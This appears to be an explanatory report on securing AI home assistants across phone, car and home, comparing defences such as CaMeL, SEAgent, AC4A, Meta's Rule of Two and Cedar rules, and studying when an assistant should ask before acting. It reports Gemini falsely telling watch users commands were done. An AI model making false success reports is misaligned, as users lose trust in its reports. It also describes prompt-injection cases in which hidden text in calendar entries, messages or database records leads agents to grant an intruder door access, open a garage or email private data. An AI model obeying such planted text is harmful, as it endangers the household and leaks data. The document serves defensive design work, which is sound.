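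Outside text can also change the details of a step. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the assistant to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But other text in the message replaced the ID with a different one, so an intruder got access instead.

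CaMeL allows rules about where data comes from, which are meant for cases like this. In this case, a rule against taking IDs from messages would also have blocked what the owner asked for. A rule that accepts only IDs on a family list would work, but an owner with such a list would have little need for the message.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together, even if they all use it. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, a user asked an orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applications stored in a database. Malicious text from the database ended up in the summary, which the orchestrator included in its instructions to a messaging agent. That agent treated all of these instructions as the user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The same could happen if Nora's assistant passed calendar text to a separate agent that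 runs the house.

The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. The software blocks any instruction that contains a tool's output, and only the instructions reach the receiving agent's planner. None of the attacks in their benchmark succeeded against this version.

### Labels, permissions and the Rule of Two

SEAgent, designed by Ji and colleagues, is a form of mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every program and no program can exempt itself. Each tool has labels for what it acts on (local data, an external service or the physical world), whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the action is. Other labels show whether its output is personal and whether anyone has vetted it.

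As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of how information flows between tools and agents, and checks each new path against its rules. One rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive change that follows from unvetted external content. If the calendar is labeled "unvetted" and the oven counts as sensitive, the path from calendar to assistant to oven matches this rule, so SEAgent stops the assistant from turning the oven on.

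SEAgent can track authority as it passes through several agents. In one demonstration, a household installed a web-search agent from an unverified source. The search agent had no access to the lock, but it got the household's trusted lock agent to unlock the front door. When SEAgent was running, it kept the door locked because the chain of agents began with an unverified one.

However, the labels apply to the whole calendar, so the rule would also block the oven after Nora's own entry, "lasagne at seven". The labels also don't change with circumstances, so a heater gets the same one whether someone is sitting beside it or the house is empty. SEAgent has a label for physical tools, but none of the four basic protections that Ji and colleagues tested uses it. Those protections cover a lock because somebody has marked it as highly sensitive.

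*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) checks only whether the user has permitted an action and does not address manipulation. Each permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading the June 2026 part of a calendar. The developer of each application supplies a function that determines which permissions each call needs. AC4A allows the call only if the permissions the user has granted cover all of them. For an agent that uses a web browser, AC4A applies the same permissions by covering the parts of the page the agent may not see or click.

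Resources form a hierarchy, so permission for a month covers every day in it. A house could have a similar hierarchy of rooms, devices and functions. But if Nora let the assistant switch on everything in the kitchen, that permission would also cover a deep fryer she bought next year. Limits on values are also awkward, because Sharma and Grossman can't yet express "checkout under 200 dollars" without treating it as a separate resource. "Heat the hall to at most 22 degrees" would have the same problem.

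Someone has to write and maintain all the translations, which Sharma and Grossman consider AC4A's biggest practical limitation. If a translation treats marking Nora as home as a harmless status change, AC4A will allow it, and Paul's routine will open the garage. Permissions also last until the user removes them, so an agent allowed to edit one event on a given date could later use the same permission to delete another.

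Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is advice for designers rather than software. It names three properties an agent may have:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these. If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the designer has to provide another reliable check.

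Nora's assistant has all three when it reads an invitation from a stranger, because it also knows when the house is empty and can open the garage. Showing it only calendar entries from the family would satisfy the rule, but then it couldn't tell her about entries from the dentist. It could instead read every entry but control only the lights, with no access to locks, cameras or the record of who is home.

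Meta's rule is easy to remember, which helps a lot when a busy developer is connecting many tools. It is also rather blunt, since switching on a lamp and opening the garage both count as changing something. A new session may still contain a stranger's text if the assistant saved it in long-term memory. Meta warns that the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes, and that people may approve requests blindly.

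### What the tests measured

Only two of these designs come with success rates. The percentages in the table are averages, and a "point" is one percentage point.

| Design | Successful attacks | Completed tasks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Fell from 12.9% to 0.2% | Fell by 21.6 points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models | The assistant can't add steps after it starts reading |
| SEAgent | Fell from 39.14% to 0% | 68.29% against 72.97% without it | Every tool needs a correct label |
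| AC4A | No figures | No figures | Every application needs a translation that somebody maintains |
| Rule of Two | No figures | No figures | The agent gives up an ability or waits for approval |

The CaMeL figures come from five models and two sets of tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested attacks using 949 cases per model in office work, messaging, banking and travel. The table's figures for the drop in completed tasks come from 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, also worked on these tests.

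Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, CaMeL reduced successful attacks by at most 1.5 points but lowered performance on the maintenance tasks by 13.4 points. On those numbers alone, it would be reasonable to leave CaMeL off.

But the attacks in this benchmark were probably too easy for the newest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's perfect score as immunity, and cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model. The better argument for CaMeL is that an invitation can't add a step to the assistant's plan, however persuasive it is. This protection matters much more for a garage door than for a lamp.

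Most of the lost tasks failed because they needed a step that the agent could identify only after reading something. If Nora's calendar shows that her mother is arriving at six and will sleep in the spare room, an ordinary assistant could decide to heat that room. Under CaMeL, an assistant could do so only if the planner had anticipated a visitor.

Other tasks failed when a sub-agent couldn't find the exact records it needed and returned similar ones, which the plan then used. In Nora's house, the oven might come on today for a dinner planned for tomorrow. The researchers ran all these tests without CaMeL's optional rules about sources. Adding those rules could stop more attacks but also block more legitimate tasks.

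SEAgent's results look better, but Ji and colleagues measured protection and usefulness on different tasks. They counted attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel work in which an agent often has to act on what it reads. One task is to invite a colleague to a messaging service using the email address on her website. SEAgent's rule against acting on unvetted external content would seem to block this even when nobody has tampered with the site. They counted completed tasks on another benchmark, where such conflicts seem to have been rare.

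In a version of that second benchmark without SEAgent's memory system, the rules wrongly blocked only two tasks. Both times, an agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would fix both tasks, but almost anyone can edit Wikipedia. A household might weaken its rules in the same way, by adding exceptions that each seem sensible.

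The 68.29% in the table is for SEAgent with its memory system on. Without the memory system, SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. The rule checks took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average in tests with several agents.

AC4A bases its evidence on two demonstrations, a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking. In the booking, an agent with permission to read the calendar for June could not read July or add an event on 29 June. This shows that AC4A enforced the permissions it was given in the cases the researchers tried. The demonstrations don't measure how often people would grant the right permissions or how often an agent would get stuck.

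### A rule for the garage door

The proposal closest to Nora's house is a set of rules for Home Assistant in *Childproofing the Control Plane* (Windley, 2026). Windley wrote them in Cedar, a language for access rules. Each request to Cedar names the agent, the action and the device, and can include facts such as the time or whether anyone is home. The rules let the agent adjust lights and heating, but let it warm one bedroom only in the evening while the owner is home. They forbid it to unlock doors, disarm the alarm or open the garage.

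The rules are a proposal, because Windley had not yet connected the agent, Cedar and Home Assistant. They also show how easily a rule can name the wrong action. The garage rule forbids "garage.open_door", but Home Assistant's action for opening a garage door is "cover.open_cover", which Windley lists earlier in the same post, so the rule as written would not match a real request. Cedar would still refuse the request, because it denies anything that no rule permits. SEAgent allows anything that no rule forbids, so the same mistake there would let the agent open the door.

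Nora wants the door to open when she arrives, so a total ban doesn't suit her. In plain words, her rule could be:

> Permit the assistant to open the garage door if the carmaker has reported Nora's car within 50 metres of the house in the past minute, the time is between 16:00 and 20:00, and the assistant has not already opened the door today. Refuse all its other requests to open the door.

Suppose the assistant asks to open the door twice in one afternoon. It first asks at 17:40, just after reading a calendar entry in which a stranger has hidden instructions. It asks again at 18:15, as Nora turns into the street.

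| What the engine checks | Request at 17:40 | Request at 18:15 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the car within 50 metres? | No, it is 11 kilometres away | Yes, it is 30 metres away |
| Is the report less than a minute old? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it between 16:00 and 20:00? | Yes | Yes |
| Is this the first opening today? | Yes | Yes |
| Decision | Refuse | Allow |

The assistant sends the same command with the same valid token both times. After the refusal, it could retry with a long explanation about a courier, but the rule doesn't take explanations as input.

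Cedar relies on other software to supply the car's position and the number of openings, and the position has to come straight from the carmaker. If the carmaker's server is down at 18:15, Cedar denies the request, and Nora has to press the button in the ordinary app.

Where the check happens also matters. In the demonstration that Windley builds on, the agent's own software queries Cedar before it uses a tool. If only Nora's agent did this, Paul's could bypass the rule, just as it could bypass her read-only setting. A check inside the home platform would apply to both agents.

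A correct rule can still permit a harmful action. Suppose Paul is on a ladder in front of the garage at 18:15, changing a bulb. The car is close, the time is right and the door hasn't opened yet today, so the engine allows the request and the door knocks him off. Nora could add a condition for people near the door, but she would need a sensor to detect them and would have to foresee this kind of accident.

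### Valid settings that are still wrong

The assistant also makes mistakes without anyone encouraging them. *Speaking to the Edge* (Hewitt, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, tested rules meant to prevent such mistakes. Hewitt built a voice assistant that runs entirely on a computer in the home and placed a "gatekeeper" program between its language model and the devices. The gatekeeper checks whether the device exists, whether it has the setting the model is trying to change, and whether the new value is allowed. For example, heating can only be set from 14 to 35 degrees.

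Hewitt played 390 recorded commands to the system through a laptop's speakers. With the larger of two models, the gatekeeper intervened in about 9% of the commands. The most common problem was a value the device doesn't support, such as "locked" for a window that can only be open or closed. The model also invented settings, and twice it invented a device. In five cases, the number was out of range, such as a request to set the air conditioner to 95.

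Of the commands, 82.05% ended with a valid result, after an average of 2.71 seconds. Some of those results were proper refusals, which counted as successes because Hewitt had applied the same rules to the expected answers. The smaller model was slightly faster and did almost as well, at 80.77%. The test did not include any attacks on the system. The models were small enough to run on one graphics card, so a current cloud model would probably make fewer of these errors.

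Hewitt describes the gatekeeper as a guarantee that no unsafe command will reach a device. That is true only if "unsafe" means outside the permitted values. Earlier in the thesis, the same family of models received a command about guarding the home. The assistant returned settings that had the front door locked and the garage door unlocked, and explained that it had "enabled security measures". Locked and unlocked are both ordinary settings for a lock, so a check of permitted values would accept them.

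The limits on the heating have the same weakness. They rule out 95 degrees, but allow 35 in a child's bedroom all night. A narrower range would help, and Nora could easily choose one for each room. Hewitt also considers having the gatekeeper correct near misses instead of refusing them. That would help with the window, since "locked" almost certainly meant "closed". But if someone asked the air conditioner for 95, perhaps thinking in Fahrenheit, the gatekeeper would change it to 35, the nearest permitted value, and the room would become very hot, so asking again seems wiser for numbers.

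### What open-ended requests lose

Strict rules cause little inconvenience when the request is exact. If Nora says "set the hall to 20 degrees", the engine enforcing the rules can block every other action without getting in her way. But "get the house ready" leaves the assistant to choose the actions, and "do whatever Paul's message asks" lets them be determined by the message, which may not be trustworthy.

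Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks in their benchmarks along these lines. Without a defence, attacks generally succeeded most often when the user had left the action itself to outside content, such as a to-do list on a web page. Progent and DRIFT, two defences that restrict an agent's actions, kept successful attacks rare even for those requests, partly by permitting only tools that read. A home assistant limited this way could find out that the family is eating at home but couldn't preheat the oven.

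The loss was severe in three groups of more open-ended tasks, covering coding, shopping and everyday assistance. With no attack under way, an agent based on the small model GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of the tasks without a defence, 18.3% with DRIFT and only 6.7% with Progent. An agent that completes so few tasks is of little use, even if it is secure.

A third design, ROPE, kept the task completion rate at 43.3%. It checks where sensitive details came from instead of fixing a list of permitted actions. With another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ROPE lowered the rate from 36.7% to 25%. Some of the researchers who ran the comparison also designed ROPE, so an outside test would be welcome. Still, the results suggest that much of the loss comes from the kind of rule used and isn't an unavoidable effect of security.

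Better models may reduce the loss further. Peters-Gill and colleagues found smaller losses with the strongest models, probably because they plan better for what they might read. Even so, a loss of 13.4 points is a lot for a household, because an assistant that had handled nine requests in ten would handle fewer than eight. In Ma and colleagues' main comparison, CaMeL gave the best protection overall but lost the most completed tasks on four of five models.

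These numbers may not carry over to homes, since most of the tasks involve email, payments and travel. The main exception is a set of attacks in Ji and colleagues' tests that aimed to cause physical harm. When these attacks arrived through a tool's output, about 22% succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded with SEAgent in place.

In some ways, limits should be much easier to set for a house than for a company whose staff use hundreds of applications. A house has a few dozen devices, most with a handful of functions, and the same requests come up every week. Hewitt considers handwritten rules practical for small and medium-sized homes, although the work grows with every new device.

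But benchmarks also leave out much of what makes controlling a house difficult. They usually record whether the agent completed a task or carried out an attack, and they count a refusal as a task not done, whatever its consequences. Nora can book a restaurant herself an hour after an engine refuses to, but if it refuses to turn the heating back on during a freezing weekend away, she may not find out until she gets home.

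## What should change when the assistant moves between phone, car and home?

On an ordinary evening, Nora asks her phone at the office to get the house ready, adds a request from the driver's seat, and dims the hall lights by talking to the kitchen speaker. All three requests can reach the home platform under the same account, and a policy engine may receive much the same command each time. But the evidence that Nora is the one asking varies a lot, and so does her chance to check what she is agreeing to, since in the car she also has to watch the road.

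### What each surface shows about the user

If Nora has set a lock code on her watch, it normally locks when she takes it off, so it can be as good evidence as an unlocked phone that she is the one making a request. But a watch is a poor place to review a request, because a long list of actions would hardly fit on the screen, and Google says its home app for watches lacks some features of the phone app.

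A request made in a car is mainly evidence that somebody has the key. Gemini is available to eligible drivers who have signed in to their Google Account in the car (Agnihotri, 2026, *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter*). Nora may have signed in on the day she collected the car and never thought about it again.

| Surface | Evidence that Nora is asking | Who else it could be |
|---|---|---|
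| Unlocked phone | Her code, face or fingerprint | Someone she handed it to, or a thief who took it unlocked |
| Watch on the wrist | Her code, perhaps from this morning | Hardly anyone, if she set a code |
| Kitchen speaker | A voice in the room | Paul, their daughter, the guest, the television |
| Her car, with her phone connected | The car key and her phone are both there | Any passenger |
| Her car, without her phone | Somebody has the key | A friend, a mechanic, a valet |

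Having the car key is a much better reason to control the car than to control the house. A valet should be able to turn on the defroster, because anyone driving needs to see out. But parking Nora's car doesn't entitle the valet to find out whether her front door is locked.

Passengers make this harder. BMW Group's *A Milestone for Human-Vehicle Interaction* presents the company's new assistant as something passengers can talk to, so Nora's daughter, in the back seat, can ask it to open the garage door.

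### What Tesla lets an app do

Tesla's Fleet API, which lets other companies' software read and control Tesla cars, divides access into scopes. Tesla's *Authentication* lists separate scopes for vehicle data, location, commands and charging. Location became separate only in 2025, and TezLab's *Why do I need to update my Tesla Account connection?* told users of its drive-tracking app that they now had to grant it. The change was worth the trouble, since the location of Nora's car is a good clue to whether she is home.

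Charging is also well separated. An app that charges the car when electricity is cheap doesn't need the scope that unlocks the doors.

Tesla's scope for commands is much too broad. It covers unlocking the car, starting it remotely, viewing its live camera, and adding or removing drivers. Smartcar, which connects apps to cars from many makers, has separate permissions for climate, locks, the trunk and navigation, but all four require this same Tesla scope. If Nora connects her assistant directly so that it can warm the seats, it can also unlock the car and add drivers. SmartThings has the same problem with door locks, but adding a driver is worse than unlocking a door once, because the new driver still has access the next day.

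Tesla adds a second check that most home devices lack. Tesla's *Virtual Keys for Third-Party Applications* and Tesla's *Vehicle Commands* describe how it works:

1. Nora signs in to Tesla and grants the app its scopes.
2. She opens a link from the app in her Tesla app and adds the new app's virtual key to the car.
3. For each command, a program called the Vehicle Command Proxy adds a digital signature made with that key.
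4. The car rejects a command that has no signature.

A thief with only the assistant's token can't unlock the car. The virtual key doesn't widen the scopes, so an app with permission only to read data still can't send commands. Most business vehicles, and Model S and X cars from before 2021, lack some of this protection because they don't need the proxy.

The signature, like a valid token, doesn't show who asked for a command. The proxy would also sign a command prompted by a stranger's calendar invitation.

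The horn and headlights respond to commands only when the car is in park. Apps can open a parked car's windows slightly or close them, but on some models they must send the user's coordinates before closing them, so that the car can check that the user is nearby. This is a sensible precaution against trapping someone's fingers, but the car relies on the app for the coordinates. Ordinary software should get them from the phone, because a language model could make them up.

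### The car's own way into the garage

Tesla's command list also includes HomeLink, a garage door remote built into some cars. A HomeLink command from the assistant could bypass Nora's rule for the garage. Once the car is parked on the drive, within radio range of the door, the command may open the garage without the home platform receiving a request to check.

The list of the assistant's home permissions would not show this. Car access can also affect the house because a Tesla account may include a home battery, and a separate scope lets an app change how much charge the battery keeps for a power cut.

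A policy engine in front of the signing program could pass on the command that starts the cabin heating and refuse all other commands, including those that trigger HomeLink or add drivers. The model would never hold the token or the key. This is better than refusing the command scope altogether, which would also prevent the assistant from opening the garage through the car but would leave it unable to warm the car.

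### What the built-in assistants control

Android Auto runs on the driver's phone and uses the car's screen and microphone. It is easy to confuse with "Google built-in", which is Google software that runs in the car itself.

Google began adding Gemini to the second kind on 30 April 2026, starting with English in the United States. Volvo Cars also offers it first to American customers with a US English account. According to Agnihotri, when a driver says it is foggy and freezing, Gemini turns up the heat and switches on the defroster. It can also report the battery level, summarise new text messages and send replies. In April, Google promised access to Gmail, Calendar and Google Home "in the near future".

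Amazon's Alexa+ already connects the car to the house. BMW planned to offer an assistant built on it to iX3 drivers in Germany and the United States from the second half of 2026. At a demonstration in January, MobileSyrup (2026) found that the assistant connected directly to the car's settings and controls. It uses the same Amazon account as the devices at home, so a driver can ask it to make sure the lights are off and the doors locked, according to Tom's Guide's *I just tested Alexa+ inside the new BMW iX3 at CES 2026*.

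That example is well chosen, because turning lights off and locking doors rarely lets anyone in. But a passenger could learn from the answer that the house is empty, and locking the doors could leave the guest outside.

Reading messages aloud also becomes riskier when Gemini can control the home in the same conversation. If a misleading text gets Gemini to turn on the car's defroster, the driver will notice and turn it off, but if it gets Gemini to open a window at home, that may go unnoticed for hours. Researchers have already used calendar invitations, and later ordinary phone messages, to make Gemini control home devices.

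### What a driver can safely approve

In 2013 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published voluntary guidelines for screens and controls built into cars. It advised carmakers to allow a task while driving only if the driver can complete it with glances away from the road that last no more than two seconds each and twelve seconds in total. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 56 metres in two seconds and 333 metres in twelve.

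A careful confirmation could use up much of that. "Open the garage once, when the car arrives, before 20:00" is ten words long and takes about two and a half seconds to read at four words a second. Nora would need a second glance to finish reading it, and more time to decide whether to agree.

The 2013 limits don't cover voice, which lets her keep her eyes on the road. But she can't skim a spoken list or look back at its second item, and she may be merging into traffic when the assistant asks a question. A "yes" in a car is also weak evidence that she approves, because she may be answering her daughter. Google warns drivers not to rely on Gemini for safety-related matters and tells them to change its settings only when parked.

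A driver can reasonably approve a single, mild action that the question states in full, such as "Set the hall to 20 degrees?" Some decisions should wait until the car is in park:

- anything that requires looking, such as checking a camera image of a courier at the door
- anything that lasts, such as adding a driver to the car or giving a guest a door code
- several actions in one question

For example, Nora doesn't need to decide about the garage door while she is on the motorway. Once she has stopped on the drive, she can see whether Paul is on his ladder in front of it.

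If she doesn't answer, the assistant should treat the silence as a refusal for now and show her the question again when she parks. If it repeated the question every minute, she would probably say "yes" just to make it stop. The platform should read whether the car is in park from the car itself, since a manipulated model could report this falsely.

Waiting can be harmful too. If the oven is on and the house is empty, turning it off shouldn't depend on whether Nora can spare attention at a roundabout. She could give permission in advance, and the assistant could tell her afterwards.

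### When a watch reports success and nothing happens

In September 2026, dozens of smartwatch users reported that Gemini had stopped controlling their homes but still told them it had carried out their commands. The fault affected lights, air conditioning and vacuum cleaners, according to *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* (McNeal, 2026). The same requests worked from phones and speakers, and the Google Home app worked on the watch.

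Google said it had fixed this, but by 18 September some drivers had a different problem, with Gemini in Android Auto refusing home commands that had worked for months. Horne (2026) reports in *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* that when one driver asked for the air conditioning, Gemini replied that it couldn't control home devices "through Google Maps while driving". Another user found that the commands still worked in the Gemini app. It was unclear whether the cause was a fault or a deliberate change that Google had not announced.

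Home routines had been unreliable in cars since the early summer. *Android Auto users are frustrated that Gemini won't run their routines* (Schenck, 2026) describes people whose phones could start a routine until the phones were connected to the car. Some then got an unrelated answer or a general error message, while others had no trouble. Users were still reporting problems with routines in October, according to ADSLZone's *Gemini en Android Auto falla con contactos y Google Home* (2026).

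These are users' complaints, mostly from online forums, so they can't show how common the faults were, but they do show that the same sentence, spoken by the same person, can have different results on a watch, a phone and a car screen. If Nora tests a limit on her phone and it works, it may still fail on her watch. That is a good reason to enforce limits in the home platform, which commands from all three devices must pass through.

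A false report is more dangerous than a refusal. If Nora tells her watch to turn off the guest's heater and hears that it is off when it is still on, she stops worrying about it. After a refusal, she at least knows to try something else, although a driver who is refused may well pick up her phone, which is worse than making a short spoken request.

Home platforms can already query a device's current state. After sending a command, the assistant should run this query and report the result, such as "The heater is off." If the device doesn't respond, the assistant should say that it sent the command but can't confirm the result. Ordinary software should generate these messages, because a language model can produce "Done" whether or not anything happened.

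Checking the state also makes retrying safer. HomeLink uses the same command to open and close a garage door. If the door opened but the assistant reported an error, Nora's second attempt would close it, perhaps onto her car.

### Should a phone session continue in the car?

Amazon promises that people can start a conversation on a device at home and continue it in the car, according to Engadget's *Alexa+ is coming to BMW vehicles*. This is useful and, for most conversations, harmless. It is less clear what should happen to the assistant's authority when the conversation moves.

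The heating should carry on when Nora gets into the car. She asked for 20 degrees from her unlocked phone, and the platform issued a grant that lasts until 19:00. The request is still hers in the car, and making her identify herself again at the wheel would be silly and slightly dangerous.

Suppose Nora gives a colleague a lift. Before leaving the office, she allowed the assistant to unlock the front door once for her guest. If the whole session moves to the car, the assistant might announce that the guest is waiting outside an empty house, and the colleague could answer in Nora's place. The permission is still valid, but the car is a bad place to discuss it because the colleague can hear. The assistant could say only that it has a question for Nora and leave the details on her locked phone.

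A new request from the car needs a new check. If someone in the car says "and open the garage too", the fact that the conversation began on an unlocked phone is no evidence about who said it.

Moving a conversation to a more trusted surface can also give a request authority it shouldn't have. The guest asks the kitchen speaker to open the garage, and the platform refuses because it can't tell who is speaking. The conversation then appears on Nora's phone, where the assistant has more authority. If the assistant retries the request on its own, the guest has used Nora's authority without her doing anything, much as the Tymshare customer used the compiler's. Nora can still open the garage for the guest, but she has to decide that herself, and the platform should record her decision as a new grant.

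These cases suggest a rule for handing over a session. The task moves, the platform checks the person and the place again, and nobody gains authority by changing surface. In symbols:

authority after the move = (what remains of the task's grants) ∩ (what the new surface allows this person to do in this place)

The sign ∩ means that an action has to be in both sets, so the new session can have less authority than the old one but never more. The hand-off is therefore a kind of attenuation. This limits what people can do through the new session, but a job already running in the platform, such as the heating, can finish under its original grant.

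The new session also needs a record of what the assistant has already done, or the garage might open twice. It needs a record of where each piece of text came from, too. When Peters-Gill and colleagues passed a summary between two agents, the second agent treated a stranger's words as the user's. Similarly, if Nora's phone marked a calendar entry as outside text but the mark didn't carry over to the car, the assistant there could mistake the entry for her own instruction.

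### A lost phone

Suppose Nora leaves her phone in a taxi. The phone is locked, so the driver can't ask the assistant for anything. But Paul's routine opens the garage when Nora's status changes to "home", and the platform uses her phone's location to set that status. If the driver brings the phone back, the garage opens as the taxi pulls up. A thief who knew the address could get in the same way without unlocking the phone.

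The rule for the garage in which the carmaker reports the car's position passes this test. The phone's location has no effect on it.

An unlocked phone is much worse, because whoever has it can do whatever the assistant allows on Nora's phone. A hand-off rule can't prevent that, but it can stop a thief from gaining more access by carrying the phone to the car. Tesla's separate PIN to Drive feature requires a four-digit code before anyone can drive, but owners and fleet managers can send a command that removes the code. If the assistant acts for Nora as the owner and can send that command, the thief can ask it to remove the code. The policy engine should refuse that command from every surface.

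Nora can immediately cut off the assistant's access to the car by removing its virtual key on the car's screen. If the car is somewhere else, she can change the app's permissions through her Tesla account, for instance from Paul's computer. Both methods have the drawback of cutting off the assistant on her watch and at home as well as on the lost phone.

It would be better to cancel only the sessions that started on that phone, including any that have since moved to another device. The platform can do this if each hand-off includes a record of where the session began. The heating can run until 19:00, since heating the hall doesn't help the thief.

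### A borrowed car

A week later, Nora lends her car to a friend. The garage rule was meant for Nora but checks only for her car, so it now fails. When the friend brings the car back at 18:15, the carmaker correctly reports that it is 30 metres from the house, and the platform lets the assistant open the door.

Nora could also require her phone to be in the car. The assistant would then not open the garage for the friend, who has only the car, or for the taxi driver, who has only the phone. A thief who takes the car with her phone inside would still meet both conditions. Nora would also have to open the garage herself when her phone's battery dies, which seems an acceptable inconvenience.

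The assistant in the car also has to detect the change. If it is still signed in as Nora, the friend could ask whether the house is locked and get an answer. When her phone isn't nearby, the assistant should offer only the car's own functions, such as heating and directions, and block access to her messages and the house.

Tesla's guest mode helps with part of this by blocking the guest from adding or removing keys at the car's screen. According to Teslemetry's *Virtual Key*, an owner can connect an outside app remotely, and a person with driver access can connect one if they also have the physical key card. Without guest mode, the friend might connect their own assistant and forget to remove it.

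However, Tesla doesn't list HomeLink, the car's own garage button, among the functions that guest mode restricts. If the button still works in guest mode, the friend can open the garage door, whatever Nora's platform allows the assistant to do.

Guest mode can also give the friend access through the Tesla app. The friend scans a single-use code on the car's screen, which expires after ten minutes, and can then see the car's live location and send it commands. This access ends when somebody drives with a key card, another guest scans a new code, or Nora turns guest mode off. She can also remove the friend remotely. But if she normally uses her phone as the key and forgets about guest mode, the friend may still be able to see where she drives the following week.

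## When should the assistant ask before it acts?

When a friend drives Nora's car home, the assistant can't tell whether Nora wants the garage open, but it could ask her. Answering on her phone takes a few seconds and might keep the family's bicycles from being stolen. If the assistant also asked about every lamp, though, she would soon approve requests without reading them, and the question about the garage would protect her much less.

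### A rule for asking

Whether a question is worth asking depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the action is wrong
- d, the chance that the person notices a wrong action when asked about it
- L, the loss if a wrong action goes ahead
- c, the cost of asking, which is mostly the person's time

If the assistant acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks first, the person stops a share d of the wrong actions, and the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L. But every question costs c, including the many about actions that were fine. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

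p × d × L > c

Suppose one action in a thousand is wrong (p = 0.001) and Nora would notice half of the wrong ones if asked (d = 0.5). A question takes ten seconds, which at $18 an hour costs her $0.05. Asking is therefore worthwhile when L is more than 0.05 ÷ (0.001 × 0.5), or $100. Switching on the wrong light wastes a few cents, so the assistant should switch on lights without asking. Opening the garage at the wrong time could cost the family $1,500 in bicycles, so the assistant should ask first, since a question that takes five cents of Nora's time prevents an average loss of 75 cents.

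These values are illustrative, and p depends heavily on how the request came about. If Nora says "open the garage door" into her unlocked phone, the action is almost certainly right. If the assistant is about to open the door after reading a stranger's invitation, p might be one in fifty, and the threshold drops to $5.

The burden of being asked also varies. A question that takes ten seconds to answer is a much greater burden if it comes at three in the morning or delays something urgent.

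The rule covers only two options, asking first and going ahead. With d = 0.5, half of the wrong garage openings still happen even when the assistant asks. If that is too many, as it would be where someone could get hurt, the platform should refuse the action or leave Nora to do it herself in the ordinary app.

### How habit lowers attention

Assuming that Nora notices half of the wrong actions is generous. In 2012, Android phones listed an app's permissions once, during installation, and the user could cancel if the list looked excessive. *Android Permissions*, by Felt, Ha and colleagues, examined whether users paid attention to the list, and it is the source of the 17% figure that Tyche's designers cite. Egelman (2012), one of the researchers, added in a presentation that 42% of the people in the laboratory did not know the permissions existed.

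Phones have since largely switched to asking while an app is running. The closest current comparison to a home assistant is probably a coding agent, which writes software on the user's computer and asks before it runs commands. Users of Claude Code, one such agent, accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

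If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. An experiment in the later article is much better evidence of carelessness. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

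Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. The testers also worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and Nora would probably take more care over her own garage. Anthropic had a reason to welcome the result, because it was about to make its product ask fewer questions. Still, a drop in attention to less than a third of its earlier level is hard to dismiss.

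The table applies the rule to these figures, with c still at $0.05, and shows how large the loss has to be before a question is worth asking.

| Chance that the person notices | If 1 action in 1,000 is wrong | If 1 action in 100 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the assumption for Nora) | $100 | $10 |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | $294 | $29 |
| 5% (testers after 50 or more requests) | $1,000 | $100 |

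A $500 mistake is just as harmful at the bottom of the table as at the top, but a question is much less likely to prevent it. Unnecessary questions therefore take time and also make later questions less effective. At 17%, asking about the garage saves about 26 cents on average, but after fifty questions about lamps, it saves less than eight. Google now requires approval before Gemini controls home devices. If that includes lamps, the requirement may make approval less effective at protecting windows.

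When people get too many questions, they also turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off the permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Someone who clicks "always allow" in the first week after connecting an agent to their home has done much the same.

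Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must have been matters of taste, so 39% is not an estimate of d, but it suggests that people read plans. Instead of a series of questions, Nora could get one plan each afternoon: hall to 20 degrees, garage open once when the car arrives, oven off. She already has an idea of what the evening should look like and can compare the plan with it.

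Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes another way to supervise an agent, in which experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something looks unusual. This works for programmers who can watch the agent on a screen. Nora can't see her oven or garage door from the office, so the assistant would have to keep her informed, and the garage door may already be open by the time she interrupts.

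### Can software answer for the person?

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of the questions with a second model that checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The second model blocked 89% of the planted commands that most of the testers had approved. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. The same rule would suit a house, because Nora would want to know if her assistant had tried three times to open the garage.

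On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. If the new default applies to tools from a connected home platform, Claude will ask Nora fewer questions unless she changes the setting.

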